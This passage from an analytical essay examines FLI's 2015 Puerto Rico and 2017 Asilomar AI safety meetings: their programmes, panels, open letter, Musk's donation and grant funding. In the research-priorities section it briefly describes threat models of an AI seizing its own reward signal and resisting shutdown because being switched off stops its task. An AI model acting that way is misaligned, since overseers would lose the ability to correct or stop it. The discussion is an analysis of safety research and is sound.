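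Simone Chambers, another political theorist, sees dangers in both private and public debate. Behind closed doors, people can rely on reasons that appeal only to their own group and that they could not defend to the public. Open debate pushes them to find better arguments that people with different interests could accept. But it also rewards what she calls "plebiscitary" reasons, which are shallow or manipulative appeals to a crowd. Musk's line about the demon shows how strongly a vivid phrase can appeal to a large audience, whatever he meant by it.

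FLI's mixed guest list probably reduced the first danger. An argument that served only Google's interests would not have persuaded an economist or a researcher from a rival company, and a risk organisation couldn't assume that computer scientists would share its premises. The protection was weaker in Puerto Rico, where the guests could have accepted a poor argument about jobs because no trade unionist was there to object.

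### What outsiders could not check

Tegmark reports "remarkable consensus" in Puerto Rico that AI needed more safety research. He may well be right, but people who weren't there have to take much of this on trust. They can read the slides and the open letter and see who attended, but they can't find out how many people raised objections, how serious those objections were, or whether anyone answered them.

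Swank and his colleagues use a simple model to show why a united front can mislead. Three experts must decide whether to make a change. All of them start out sceptical of it, and each then privately judges whether it would work. A competent expert always judges correctly, while an incompetent one guesses at random. Competent experts therefore always agree, so any disagreement shows that at least one of the three is incompetent.

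Suppose the experts make the change only if all three favour it. An outsider who sees nothing but the decision can infer from a change that they were unanimous, whereas the status quo might mean that they were divided. If the outsider originally gave each expert a probability *p* of being competent, the revised probability is:

- after a change, *p* × (1 + 2*p* + *p*²) / (1 + 3*p*²)
- after no change, *p* × (7 − 2*p* − *p*²) / (7 − 3*p*²)

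If *p* starts at 50%, it rises to about 64% after a change and falls to 46% after no change, so the experts look better if they make the change. When only two of the three favour it, a group that cares enough about its reputation will sometimes go ahead anyway, and all three will claim afterwards that they agreed from the start.

An announcement that a famously sceptical profession now supports safety research is impressive for much the same reason. Outsiders assume the evidence was strong enough to win over nearly everyone, and they can't see the doubts that people put aside. The committee of three is only an analogy, because FLI's guests were a larger group and had no binding decision to make.

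A formal vote can hide a lot of disagreement. Greenspan's proposals included guidance about the likely direction of future rate changes, and voting members of the Fed's committee spoke against that guidance 49% of the time, but only 7.5% of the committee's official votes were dissents. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), the chair's unusual power explains why the committee often presents a united front despite pervasive disagreement. The same could happen at a conference if guests deferred to its most eminent speakers or didn't want to spoil a pleasant weekend.

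FLI can reasonably reply to complaints about secrecy that its guests were mostly private citizens who couldn't pass laws or set interest rates, so the public has much less right to hear their conversations than those of a legislature. But FLI wanted the meetings to influence research funding and, later, policy, and much of that influence rested on the claim that leading experts agreed. The people this claim was meant to persuade have some right to ask how much the experts agreed, and about what.

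*Secret Government* (2021), a book about the drawbacks of political publicity, defends closed debate more generally. It argues that legislators should deliberate in private, but only if outsiders can hold them to account and the participants are chosen in a particular way. FLI partly met the first condition by publishing names, slides and the documents the meetings produced. It did much less to meet the second, since the organisers controlled the invitations, ran the discussions and reported on them afterwards.

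FLI could have published a short summary of the Puerto Rico meeting that included the main objections without attributing them. The Fed has published some account of each committee meeting since 1936, usually in this form. The official Chatham House Rule would have allowed it, though FLI's own version would have required it to ask the speakers first. As it is, an attendee who argued in Puerto Rico that the whole subject was a distraction would appear in FLI's account only as a name in a photograph caption. For Asilomar, the nearest equivalent to a summary is Alexander's blog post, which reports that people at some tables nearly came to blows over the draft principles, but not what they were arguing about.

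## Arranging the programme

The two meetings had nearly the same outline. At each, FLI gave superintelligence one afternoon, late on the second full day, after sessions on economics and on how researchers might build human-level AI. Guests spent most of their time in the main hall listening to sessions on other subjects.

| Session | Puerto Rico, 3–5 January 2015 | Asilomar, 6–8 January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
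| First morning | Overview talks on law, economics, human-level AI and the long-term future | Keynotes on progress since 2015 |
| First afternoon | AI's effect on the economy | Automation, income and purpose |
| Second morning | Creating human-level AI | Creating human-level AI |
| Second afternoon | "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" | "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" |
| Third morning | Law and ethics | Law, policy and ethics |

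Each meeting had five three-hour plenary sessions, or 15 hours in total. Three of those hours, or 20%, were about superintelligence or an intelligence explosion.

That figure is a little misleading, because very advanced AI came up elsewhere too. The Future of Life Institute opened the Puerto Rico meeting with a morning of review talks, one on each of its four themes. Two of those talks, Sutton's on human-level AI and Russell's on the long-term future, were about machines that nobody had built. If we count half of that morning, the whole session on human-level AI, and the afternoon on an intelligence explosion, advanced AI took up 7½ of the 15 hours.

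The workshop for grant recipients makes a bigger difference at Asilomar, where anyone who stayed for all five days heard far more about safety than someone who arrived for the main conference. Conn's programme lists another 13 hours of talks and panels on 4 and 5 January, nearly all about AI safety research. One panel debated whether a self-improving machine would take off quickly, slowly or not at all.

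The main conference audience heard a summary of the workshop on the first morning. *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI* (Krakovna, 2017) began with how to give a machine complicated human values. Russell proposed letting it learn from watching people act. Owain Evans of the Future of Humanity Institute had pointed out that people often act inconsistently and against their own interests, so the machine would need to correct for human biases. AI researchers routinely have technical discussions like this, and the audience heard this one a day before any speaker asked them to consider superintelligence.

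### What the order did to the argument

In the 2015 programme, a note on the session about human-level AI told participants to wait until the four o'clock session to ask about ethics, whether machines would have goals, and what would happen after human-level AI was reached.

The argument for worrying about advanced AI has three steps: researchers build a machine with human-level ability, it or its successors go far beyond that level, and the result behaves in ways that people don't want and can't stop. The note limited the morning to the first step, which AI researchers knew most about. They also had the most reason to like it, since two of the morning's speakers, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dileep George of the start-up Vicarious, worked for companies with large ambitions. A researcher who had spent three hours discussing when human-level AI might arrive would have found it harder to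 dismiss the afternoon's subject as science fiction.

To use invented numbers, suppose a guest gives the first step an 80% chance, the second 50% if the first happens, and the third 30% if both do. The chance of a disaster is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 12%. This guest doesn't expect a disaster, but 12% is easily enough to justify some research, and FLI only needed people to accept that some research was justified.

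The order would have had much less effect on someone who doubted the later steps. If another guest starts with 20%, 10% and 10%, the product is 0.2%, and raising the first number to 80% in the morning session brings it to only 0.8%. The arrangement therefore suited people like Ng, who mainly thought advanced AI was a long way off, better than people like Yann LeCun, who thought it would not be hostile. The full headline of Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun* attributes to him the view that robots won't seek world domination, and three hours on when such robots might arrive would not have changed that view.

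There is a good innocent reason for the note. In a mixed audience, someone would soon have raised the end of the world, and the researchers would never have got to discuss the state of their own field. But it is hard to discuss how a machine will be built without discussing what goals it will have. The same session covered whether human-level AI would come from engineering or from whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software. An emulated person would presumably have a person's goals, while an engineered system might have very different ones or none.

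The 2017 programme has no such note. Its session on human-level AI also covered how to make future systems do what we want "without crashing, malfunctioning or getting hacked". A researcher who thought superintelligence was nonsense could still want that, so FLI had a way to discuss safety before the afternoon on superintelligence.

### Who sat on the panels

A typical session in Puerto Rico began with a few 20-minute talks, and then the speakers joined other guests for a panel discussion. Three talks would take an hour and leave up to two hours for argument.

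The organisers clearly tried to mix professions. The law session included Vladeck, who had enforced consumer protection law in the US, Google's chief lawyer Kent Walker, and Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI. One question the organisers set was what would happen if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 deaths a year on American roads. According to the programme, the manufacturers would face 16,000 lawsuits rather than be thanked for the lives saved.

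The session on an intelligence explosion had a similar mix of professions, with a philosopher, a novelist, two businessmen and several people who worked on AI. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave talks, and the other panellists included Murray Shanahan, Shane Legg of DeepMind, MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. Their opinions varied less. Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and Yudkowsky were all risk advocates, and nobody listed in the programme was as dismissive as Brooks. The session was billed as a question about whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, but it isn't obvious who was there to argue for fiction. Selman probably came closest to putting the sceptics' case, when he described what the AAAI panel had thought in 2009.

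The same thing happened at Asilomar on 7 January, when the morning and afternoon panels were very different. The morning panel on human-level AI had LeCun, Bengio, Etzioni and Hassabis, with Anca Dragan of Berkeley, Jürgen Schmidhuber of the Swiss AI Lab, and researchers from IBM and Apple. The eight worked for rival organisations and disagreed about a great deal. Only Hassabis returned for the afternoon's main panel, where he joined Musk, Bostrom, Tallinn, Russell, Selman, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and the writer Sam Harris.

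Tegmark moderated the panel. All nine panellists agreed that superintelligence was possible, according to The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn’t kill us* (2017). He also asked how soon it would follow human-level AI. Everyone except Musk thought it would take years, according to 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017). Big Think reports that Musk expected a machine to go from matching the cleverest human to surpassing all of humanity in a "matter of days", though the 33rd Square article suggests he may have been playing to the crowd.

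The panel had only nine members, all chosen by the organisers. Their answers were far too little evidence for The Next Web to conclude that there no longer seemed to be any debate about whether computers would become more intelligent than humans, only about when. If FLI had included Ng, Etzioni and Brooks, the panel might well have agreed less.

Harris did reply to one common sceptical argument. He said that people find it consoling to hear that superintelligence is 50 or 100 years away, but that this assumes we know how long it will take to build it safely. It is a good point, and the obvious person to answer it was Ng, who was not on this panel but had been on one about jobs the day before. With nine people on stage, nobody had much time to develop an answer anyway. If the discussion lasted an hour, each of them had less than seven minutes.

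A sceptic and a risk advocate did argue directly in the session's other panel, which covered technical safety research and had members from DeepMind, OpenAI, FLI, Stanford and MIRI. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) directs readers to a point 22 minutes into the recording, where MIRI's director, Nate Soares, had a "back-and-forth" with LeCun. The newsletter doesn't summarise the exchange. LeCun is not on the programme's list of panellists, so he presumably joined in from the audience. If so, one of the most direct exchanges of the afternoon happened only because a sceptic in the audience chose to speak.

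Guests in the audience couldn't always raise objections in time. At one economics panel, Alexander heard several economists enthusiastically propose teaching unemployed truck drivers to code. He wanted to ask how this would work when 30–50% of children fail high school algebra, but the panel had moved on by the time he found the statistic.

### The hours outside the hall

In Puerto Rico, the organisers set aside two and a quarter hours after lunch on each of the two full days for what the programme calls "free play/breakout sessions on the beach". After coffee, the groups spent fifteen minutes reporting back to everyone. Asilomar had two hours of breakouts on each of its two full days. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), groups used them to discuss what became the Asilomar Principles.

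From the welcome reception on 5 January 2017 to the final lunch, the Asilomar timetable has 17½ hours of meals and receptions, compared with 15 hours of plenary sessions. The four-hour banquet came straight after the superintelligence session, so people could carry on the argument over dinner. The banquet also followed the superintelligence session in 2015, when FLI had Musk's donation to tell the guests about as well.

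Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that his highlight of Asilomar was the people. He already knew many of the arguments, but he valued meeting researchers he had known only online or by reputation, and he had since begun working with some of them. Conn replied that most of the people FLI had talked to had also picked out the people and the interactions.

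Roman Yampolskiy, a University of Louisville computer scientist who wrote about the dangers of superintelligence, gave a more practical answer in *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (Conn, 2017). He said he had benefited most from "insider information" from leaders of the AI industry, which he expected to guide his future research. An academic could hardly have got that from a published talk. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) describes a similar benefit from Puerto Rico, where MIRI met people from DeepMind and Vicarious. Six months later, MIRI was still building relationships with both companies.

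These are plausible accounts of what people get out of any good conference. But Lin and Yampolskiy both signed the Asilomar Principles and gave their accounts to an FLI employee for publication, and all three people already worked on the ethics or safety of AI. They benefited because the meetings gave them access to the people building the technology. It is harder to say whether the builders benefited as much, and the sceptics' experience matters more for judging whether the meetings changed minds.

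Lin did mention learning things that surprised him, including Kurzweil's remark on the superintelligence panel that even perfect AI would leave the social and political problem of guarding against its abuse. Lin came away thinking that safety was "very much a non-technical problem". This differed somewhat from the view the technical safety researchers were promoting, which suggests that mixing fields could also lead participants to other conclusions.

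### Were the familiar topics a cover?

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander gave a more mischievous explanation for the timetable. He called the Asilomar meeting partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research". In his telling, FLI offered people free food to spend a few days on autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and lost jobs, and put an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle. Attendees could then tell their friends they had gone to hear about lost jobs, and had listened to Musk on superintelligence only because they were already there.

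Once there, they heard eminent people call for an end to the taboo. The story of the postdoc and the professor, each hiding his interest in AI safety from the other, came from a talk about "breaking the taboo". Alexander doesn't name the speaker, but says the talk was one of the best received of the conference. The programme could have helped to create common knowledge because researchers who had needed an excuse to attend heard a room full of colleagues applaud the idea that they didn't need one.

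Alexander was joking about the Go players, but FLI did have reason to give its guests a respectable excuse to attend, as the mild title of the Puerto Rico meeting suggests. If the programme had been entirely about superintelligence, every guest would have had to explain why they were going.

The plainer explanation is that FLI included jobs, weapons and the law because they were important. Economics and law each had a full three-hour session at both meetings, as much time as superintelligence had. If FLI had wanted those sessions only as an alibi, it would not have needed to fill them with people who had serious things to say, such as the economist Jeffrey Sachs and Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union, two of Lin's favourite speakers.

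Alexander's notes support this. He reports that most of the economists at Asilomar thought technological unemployment was real and already happening. A few cited a recent paper's estimate that each additional robot reduced employment by about seven workers. He wondered whether economists who go to AI conferences were a biased sample, so he looked up a survey of leading economists, who were uncertain but leaned towards the same view. Many of the lawyers and political scientists concentrated on autonomous weapons, so superintelligence may have been a digression for them as well as for the economists.

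Some of the sceptics felt the same. LeCun told Axios that rapid technological advances tend to concentrate wealth, and complained that many politicians refused to accept that they had to address how it was distributed. The conference spent three hours on the economy, which gave him a good reason to attend whatever he thought about superintelligence.

The near-term topics were probably both important and useful as cover. They had to be substantial to work as cover, since a professor couldn't convincingly tell colleagues she went for the economics if the programme included little of it. Alexander's theory doesn't require FLI to have deceived anyone, though guests may have misled their colleagues at home. The organisers mentioned superintelligence when they invited him and printed it in the programme as a session title.

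The cover theory also fits Asilomar less well than Puerto Rico in one respect. By 2017 FLI had already held a conference on the subject, published an open letter about it and given out grants, so a researcher who accepted its invitation could no longer pretend very convincingly not to know its interests.

### What discussion does to opinions

Who talked to whom partly determined how likely the discussions were to improve participants' opinions. Research on group discussion provides two quite different precedents.

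The encouraging one is deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the late 1980s. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for a few days to talk in small moderated groups and question experts from competing sides. The participants then retake the survey. In September 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues did this near Dallas with 523 registered American voters, in an event called America in One Room. The share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to live and work in the country legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats also became less keen on some expensive proposals from their own side.

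The worry is group polarisation, the tendency of people who already lean one way to lean further after talking to each other. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie put about sixty people from Colorado into ten small groups to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Groups from liberal Boulder generally became more liberal, and groups from conservative Colorado Springs more conservative. Members of each group also agreed with each other more afterwards, even in their anonymous answers. One likely reason is that members of a one-sided group hear many new arguments for their side and few against it. Another is that people don't want to seem less committed than the rest of their group.

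At least the mixture of guests at Puerto Rico suited the better result. If FLI had divided the 79 people in the photograph at random into groups of about eight, more than nine groups in ten would have included at least one of the 20 people from risk organisations, but those people would have been a majority in only about one group in fifty. Most sceptics would have met at least one risk advocate without being outnumbered by risk advocates.

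But guests probably did not sort themselves so evenly on a beach. At the 2017 workshop, they signed up for breakout sessions during the welcome reception, so they could choose subjects they already liked and people who shared their interests. The mix of opinions also depended on the question. Guests disagreed widely about when human-level AI would arrive, so a conversation about that could easily have moved people in either direction. But most of those who accepted an invitation to Asilomar probably already leaned towards thinking AI safety research was worth doing. Talking to each other would then tend to make them more enthusiastic, whether or not they had heard better arguments.

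FLI also omitted most of the safeguards of a deliberative poll. It chose its guests individually, and its founders and committee members gave talks and moderated panels. It provided no neutral briefing. MIRI wrote a series of overview papers on its own research agenda especially for Puerto Rico, but a deliberative poll would have given sceptics equal space in the briefing materials.

Soares recalls arriving in Puerto Rico ready to answer objections to the idea that superintelligent machines were a serious risk, but finding what he calls a "rapidly-formed consensus" that there were many challenges ahead. He was writing to MIRI's supporters the day before it launched a fundraiser, so he had a reason to make the change sound dramatic, but he may well have described the mood accurately. He would have seen a quick consensus if the arguments were good and people were open to them, or if the guests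 already mostly agreed and spent three days encouraging each other.

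## The 2015 open letter and the grant money

FLI wanted to influence researchers who had not attended the Puerto Rico meeting and had only the guests' word that people there had agreed about anything. So the organisers came with a list of research projects to discuss, a letter supporting such research, and a donor ready to pay for some of it.

### Drawing up the list

Tegmark says FLI collected ideas for AI safety research from around the world before the meeting and asked for comments on them. Stuart Russell and a group of young volunteers then condensed the ideas into a single document. Of the volunteers, Tegmark singles out Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute, and János Krámar and Richard Mallah of FLI's local organising team. The guests in Puerto Rico suggested further changes before FLI finished the document.

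The final version of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) thanks 18 people by name for their feedback, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, the AAAI president Tom Dietterich, and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI. All but two of the 18 are in the conference photograph. People find it easier to sign something they have helped to write, and by asking for comments FLI could also learn in advance what would put them off.

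Much of the document is about economics, law and ethics. It groups the computer science under four headings, used once for the near future and again for machines that might outperform people at most cognitive tasks.

| Problem | Near-term example | Long-term example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: did we build the system right? | Proving that a self-driving car's software obeys certain constraints | Proving something about a system that repeatedly modifies itself |
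| Validity: did we build the right system? | A robot told to vacuum up as much dirt as possible dumps the dirt and collects it again | A very capable system takes control of its own reward signal |
| Security: can we keep attackers out? | Finding bugs that hackers could exploit | Building a "container" for a system that might itself do harm |
| Control: if we built it wrong, can we fix it? | Passing control between a car and its driver | Designing a system that will let people switch it off |

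Russell and colleagues repeated the headings, which made the strangest ideas look like extensions of ordinary engineering. Programmers already know that software can follow a bad specification perfectly, and the vacuum cleaner example comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook. The long-term problem of control depends on a similar argument. A machine that chooses whatever actions will best complete its task has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even if it feels no anger or fear of death, because it can't complete the task once it is off.

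To justify starting so early, the authors used the same home-insurance comparison as Tegmark. They added that few people would confidently call the chance of very capable AI negligible, given how badly experts had done at such predictions. Their example was the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But AI researchers have often made the opposite mistake and promised too much too soon, so the example is a better argument against certainty like Rodney Brooks's than for expecting a breakthrough.

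"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" left superintelligence and the intelligence explosion until the end of its long-term section. Even there, it quoted both the AAAI panel's scepticism about such an explosion and the panel's support for more research.

### What a signatory agreed to

The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is much shorter and milder than the document. The first of its four paragraphs is mostly about how well AI research has been going. The signatories then say that AI will probably affect society more and more and might help to eradicate disease and poverty. They recommend more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, which they explain as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They conclude that such research is important and timely,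 and that some of it can start now.

The letter doesn't contain the words "risk", "danger", "safety" or "superintelligence". It also contains no estimate of when machines might match people and no request for anyone to slow down. The signatories didn't promise to do any of the research themselves.

Because the letter asked for research, people with almost any estimate of the risk could sign it. Even someone who put the chance of catastrophe at zero could sign because they cared about self-driving cars. If FLI had instead asked people to sign a statement that advanced AI had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, anyone who put the chance at 5% or thought it was impossible to estimate would have had to refuse. Those who did sign would have risked looking foolish later. The letter also said that AI deserved more research, and few professors object to hearing that about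 their own field.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, could sign the letter without changing his mind about anything, so his signature might reveal little. Russell and colleagues cite a 1994 paper in which he and Dan Weld had already argued that society would reject autonomous agents without some credible way of making them safe. In November 2016 he was arguing publicly with Russell, the letter's first signatory. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016) criticised people who denied that AI might threaten humanity's survival, and Etzioni wrote a response.

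It is also unclear how far signatories were endorsing the longer document. According to the letter, the document "gives many examples" of useful research. Russell and colleagues went further when they later wrote that the letter had collected over 8,000 signatures "in support of the research priorities outlined here". Someone who signed because they cared about privacy or jobs may not have meant to support research on machines that resist being switched off.

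### Who signed

FLI published the letter on 11 January 2015, six days after the meeting ended. Its website now gives the date as 28 October, but that must be wrong, because Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) announced the letter on FLI's site on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported the same day that more than 70 people had signed, including Russell, Dietterich, Eric Horvitz, Peter Norvig and all three founders of DeepMind.

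Tegmark says that he and his colleagues passed the letter round in Puerto Rico and that "almost everyone" signed. We can partly check this against a list of the earliest signatories, which AAAI's magazine printed that winter when it republished the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The list includes 64 of the 79 people in the conference photograph (81%), and some of the other 15 may have signed later.

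Those 15 include Richard Sutton, who had defended superhuman machines as a welcome next step, as well as the economists Robin Hanson and Andrew McAfee and the lawyers Kent Walker and David Vladeck. They did not necessarily object to the letter. Walker, for example, was Google's chief lawyer and may simply have avoided signing things.

Seven of the first 16 people on the list are not in the photograph. They are Horvitz, Norvig, Etzioni, Guruduth Banavar of IBM, and the three best-known pioneers of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. FLI evidently didn't need to bring people to a three-day meeting to get their signatures. This suggests that the letter succeeded because of its wording, and it makes the guests' signatures weak evidence that the meeting changed their minds.

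The magazine's editor says the names are in order, but it probably isn't the order in which people signed. Russell is first, followed by the presidents of AI societies and the founders of AI companies. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and their colleagues come much later, and Tegmark is near the end, which would be odd if he had circulated the letter. Whoever arranged the list made sure AI researchers would see their most respected colleagues first.

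Some risk advocates also worried about how their own signatures would look. In *Research priorities for artificial intelligence*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum popular with risk advocates, one commenter asked whether members should sign in large numbers or avoid resembling a giant puppy "jumping up and down while barking loudly". Another was impressed that FLI had got Hinton, LeCun and Bengio to sign, and recalled asking Bengio about the ethics of machine learning at a conference in 2014. Bengio responded by asking whether the commenter was a reporter. We have only the commenter's word for this, but it fits Tegmark's claim that researchers were wary of discussing such things in public.

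The number of signatures rose quickly after Musk tweeted a link to the sign-up page. The Future of Humanity Institute soon reported more than 5,000, the AAAI magazine reported nearly 7,000 when it went to press, and FLI now reports 11,251. Volunteers in India and Boston worked in shifts to remove joke signatures such as "HAL 9000" and "Skynet". These totals are weak evidence of expert opinion because the genuine signatories included students, artists, filmmakers and futurists. The first hundred names are much better evidence of what AI researchers were willing to support.

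### How the press described it

Some reports were fairly sober, such as *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), which described a call for attention to safety and ethics. But Statt (2015) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, for the technology site CNET, that the signatories were pledging to coordinate progress so that AI would not grow beyond humanity's control, a pledge the letter does not contain.

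Bart Selman, the fourth name on the list, objected to this sort of coverage. In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), he complained that the popular press always went for the "really extreme angle" of superintelligence and AI taking over. He said the signatories were trying to show that this was one possible worry, but "not that big of a worry for us". He was more concerned that a system might achieve a general goal in a way its designers hadn't expected. The magazine's example was a mortgage company's software digging too deeply into an applicant's data. Selman thought research on runaway AI was a job for "a few people", who could start by defining the problem. Viktoriya Krakovna of FLI was also alarmed that journalists had concentrated almost entirely on superintelligence.

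Selman had helped to organise the meeting, contributed to the letter and the document, and spoken at the session on an intelligence explosion. If he signed the letter partly to calm people about superintelligence, and Bostrom signed it after writing a book about the danger, they agreed on much less than their signatures suggest. They did agree that the research was worth doing, which was what FLI had asked for.

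The magazine soon updated its story because Musk had announced a $10 million donation and said that human civilisation might not recover from some of the possible outcomes. It admitted that it had either underplayed FLI's interest in acting on superintelligence or underestimated how panicked Musk was. The Christian Science Monitor headlined its story *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015). The donation made it much harder for Selman and Krakovna to persuade journalists that the letter was mainly about something else.

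### How Musk came to pay

The story of the donation comes from Tegmark, who negotiated it and tells it with obvious excitement. When he and Musk first spoke by phone in 2014, Musk agreed to join FLI's scientific advisory board and said he might pay for a research programme that FLI could announce in Puerto Rico. They discussed the plan again when Musk visited MIT that October.

On 27 December, a week before the meeting, Tegmark spoke to Musk on a phone line to Uruguay that kept cutting out. Musk said, "I don't think this is gonna work." He feared that a safety programme might provide "a false sense of security", letting reckless researchers press ahead while paying lip service to safety. Tegmark described the benefits of making the subject mainstream and getting more researchers to work on it. After the call dropped, Musk emailed to say that the documents looked fine and that he was happy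 to give $5 million over three years, adding, "Maybe we should make it $10M?"

Musk's worry was serious, and Tegmark's reply, as he reports it, did not really answer it. More safety research would help people who wanted to build AI carefully, but it would not stop a careless company from citing that research, or paying for a little of its own, and then carrying on as before. Tegmark could reasonably have said that careless companies would carry on anyway and it was better for the research to exist.

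In Puerto Rico, Musk approved the detailed plans in the Tegmarks' hotel room and recorded an interview about the donation. FLI had scheduled the announcement for 7 p.m. on Sunday 4 January, at the end of the session on an intelligence explosion. Fifteen minutes before Tegmark was due at the session, Musk's assistant called to say that the announcement might not happen. SpaceX was two days from a launch in which it hoped to land a rocket's first stage on a ship for the first time, and the team didn't want other news about Musk to distract from it. Anthony Aguirre pointed out that nobody, including the AI researchers, wanted publicity for the donation yet. So they agreed that Musk would announce the gift without naming a sum, and that Tegmark would ask everyone to keep it secret for nine days, or longer if the rocket exploded on launch.

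Tegmark, who was moderating the panel, told the speakers to stay in their seats afterwards without explaining why. After the applause, he said he was happy about the consensus on the need for research. He also said that since the session had included talk of serious risks, it would be nice to raise everyone's spirits before the banquet. Then he gave the microphone to Musk, who said he would donate a large amount of money to AI safety research. By Tegmark's account, the audience applauded enthusiastically.

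The announcement of the gift was cleverly staged. The guests had just heard about some of the most frightening possibilities in the field, and now they could applaud a practical response and see everyone else applauding too, including the eminent people still on stage. But audiences usually applaud a generous gift, especially when some of their members might receive part of it, so the applause can't show how many guests the arguments had persuaded.

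FLI announced the full sum on 15 January, four days after publishing the letter. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) carried the announcement and quoted Musk as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and was therefore giving the money. If Tegmark's dates are right, Musk had offered the money 15 days before FLI published the letter, and before the guests had arrived in Puerto Rico, though anyone reading his statement would assume that the letter had led to the donation.

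Musk may still have been honest. He may well have found the researchers' support reassuring, and he had not yet committed himself in public when the assistant called. But the public version was convenient for FLI, because a billionaire following scientists' advice is more impressive than scientists signing a letter after he has promised to fund their field.

### Where the money went

About a week after the public announcement, FLI opened a website where researchers could apply for grants. The Open Philanthropy Project agreed to add to Musk's money. One reason, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, was that AI might match people at a wide range of cognitive tasks this century, which could lead to deliberate misuse or catastrophic accidents.

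Tegmark and his colleagues weren't sure how many people would apply, because the topic was new and the deadline was short. About 300 teams applied, asking for about $100 million in total. A panel of AI professors and other researchers chose 37 of them, and in July 2015 FLI awarded those teams about $7 million for projects lasting up to three years.

The average award was therefore about $190,000. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* describes one of $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control", and another of $1.5 million for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge. The larger award went to the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial* (2015). Over a fifth of the money went to these two organisations, which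 were already worried about AI, and one of them had helped to pay for the Puerto Rico meeting. Without the $1.5 million award, the average falls to about $150,000.

Most of the other known recipients were more useful for changing opinion within AI. Of the 25 people on Conn's programme for the workshop before the Asilomar meeting, 14 are not in the Puerto Rico photograph. The newcomers included Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, Percy Liang of Stanford and Vincent Conitzer of Duke, all AI researchers at leading universities. Liang spoke in a session on controlling AI systems and managing their uncertainty, and Conitzer spoke in one on teaching machines human values. Other sessions covered verification, governance and how to train new safety researchers.

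A grant helped a professor justify working on safety. She could tell her head of department that she had won money in a competition judged by other AI professors, and universities generally value researchers who bring in money. She could also hire a student, who would publish papers and perhaps make a career in the subject. She could do all this without thinking that a catastrophe was likely. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University and one of the recipients, joked to Tegmark that he knew FLI had established a research field once the meetings got boring.

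FLI's document was also so broad that researchers in software verification or computer security could apply by describing their usual projects as AI safety, without changing them much. It even recommended inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what someone wants by watching what they do. Russell had published a paper on it in 2000 with Andrew Ng, later one of the best-known sceptics about AI risk. So some of the apparent growth in safety research after 2015 may have come from relabelling existing work.

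### Did the money buy agreement?

Money can't explain most of the signatures. The public didn't learn about the donation until four days after FLI published the letter, and far more people signed than applied for grants. Money is harder to rule out for the guests in Puerto Rico, who heard Musk's announcement on the last evening of the meeting, because Tegmark doesn't say whether they signed before or after it.

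The objection is stronger for what happened later. All 25 people who presented grant-funded work at the workshop stayed for the Asilomar meeting and made up about one in six of its guests. Three of them, Russell, Selman and Francesca Rossi, were on the scientific organising committees for both meetings. They were obvious candidates for grants because few senior AI researchers had shown any interest in the subject. But Tegmark doesn't name the reviewers or explain how they handled such connections.

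Tegmark replies that somebody had to pay, because government agencies had until then offered "essentially no support" for AI safety research. This is only partly true if AI safety means everything in FLI's document. Russell and colleagues give two examples of relevant work funded by DARPA, the American military's research agency, one on software that engineers can prove correct and one on secure computer systems. Tegmark's claim is much more plausible for research on very advanced AI, such as how to build a machine that will let people switch it off. Academics could hardly have done much of that without private money, and the people most willing to give it were those already worried.

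Funders commonly believe that the work they fund is important. Cancer charities do, and nobody regards their research grants as bribes. But FLI also brought researchers together to find out what they agreed on, and then publicised the results. If a grant recipient told the Asilomar meeting that safety research was valuable, this was weaker evidence than the same opinion from someone like LeCun, who wasn't among the recipients on the programme.

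## Drafting the Asilomar Principles

In Puerto Rico, FLI had asked its guests to comment on a research document and sign a mild letter. At Asilomar, it asked them to help write a list of principles for the whole field, on subjects from privacy to machines far more capable than any that existed.

### From a pile of reports to 23 statements

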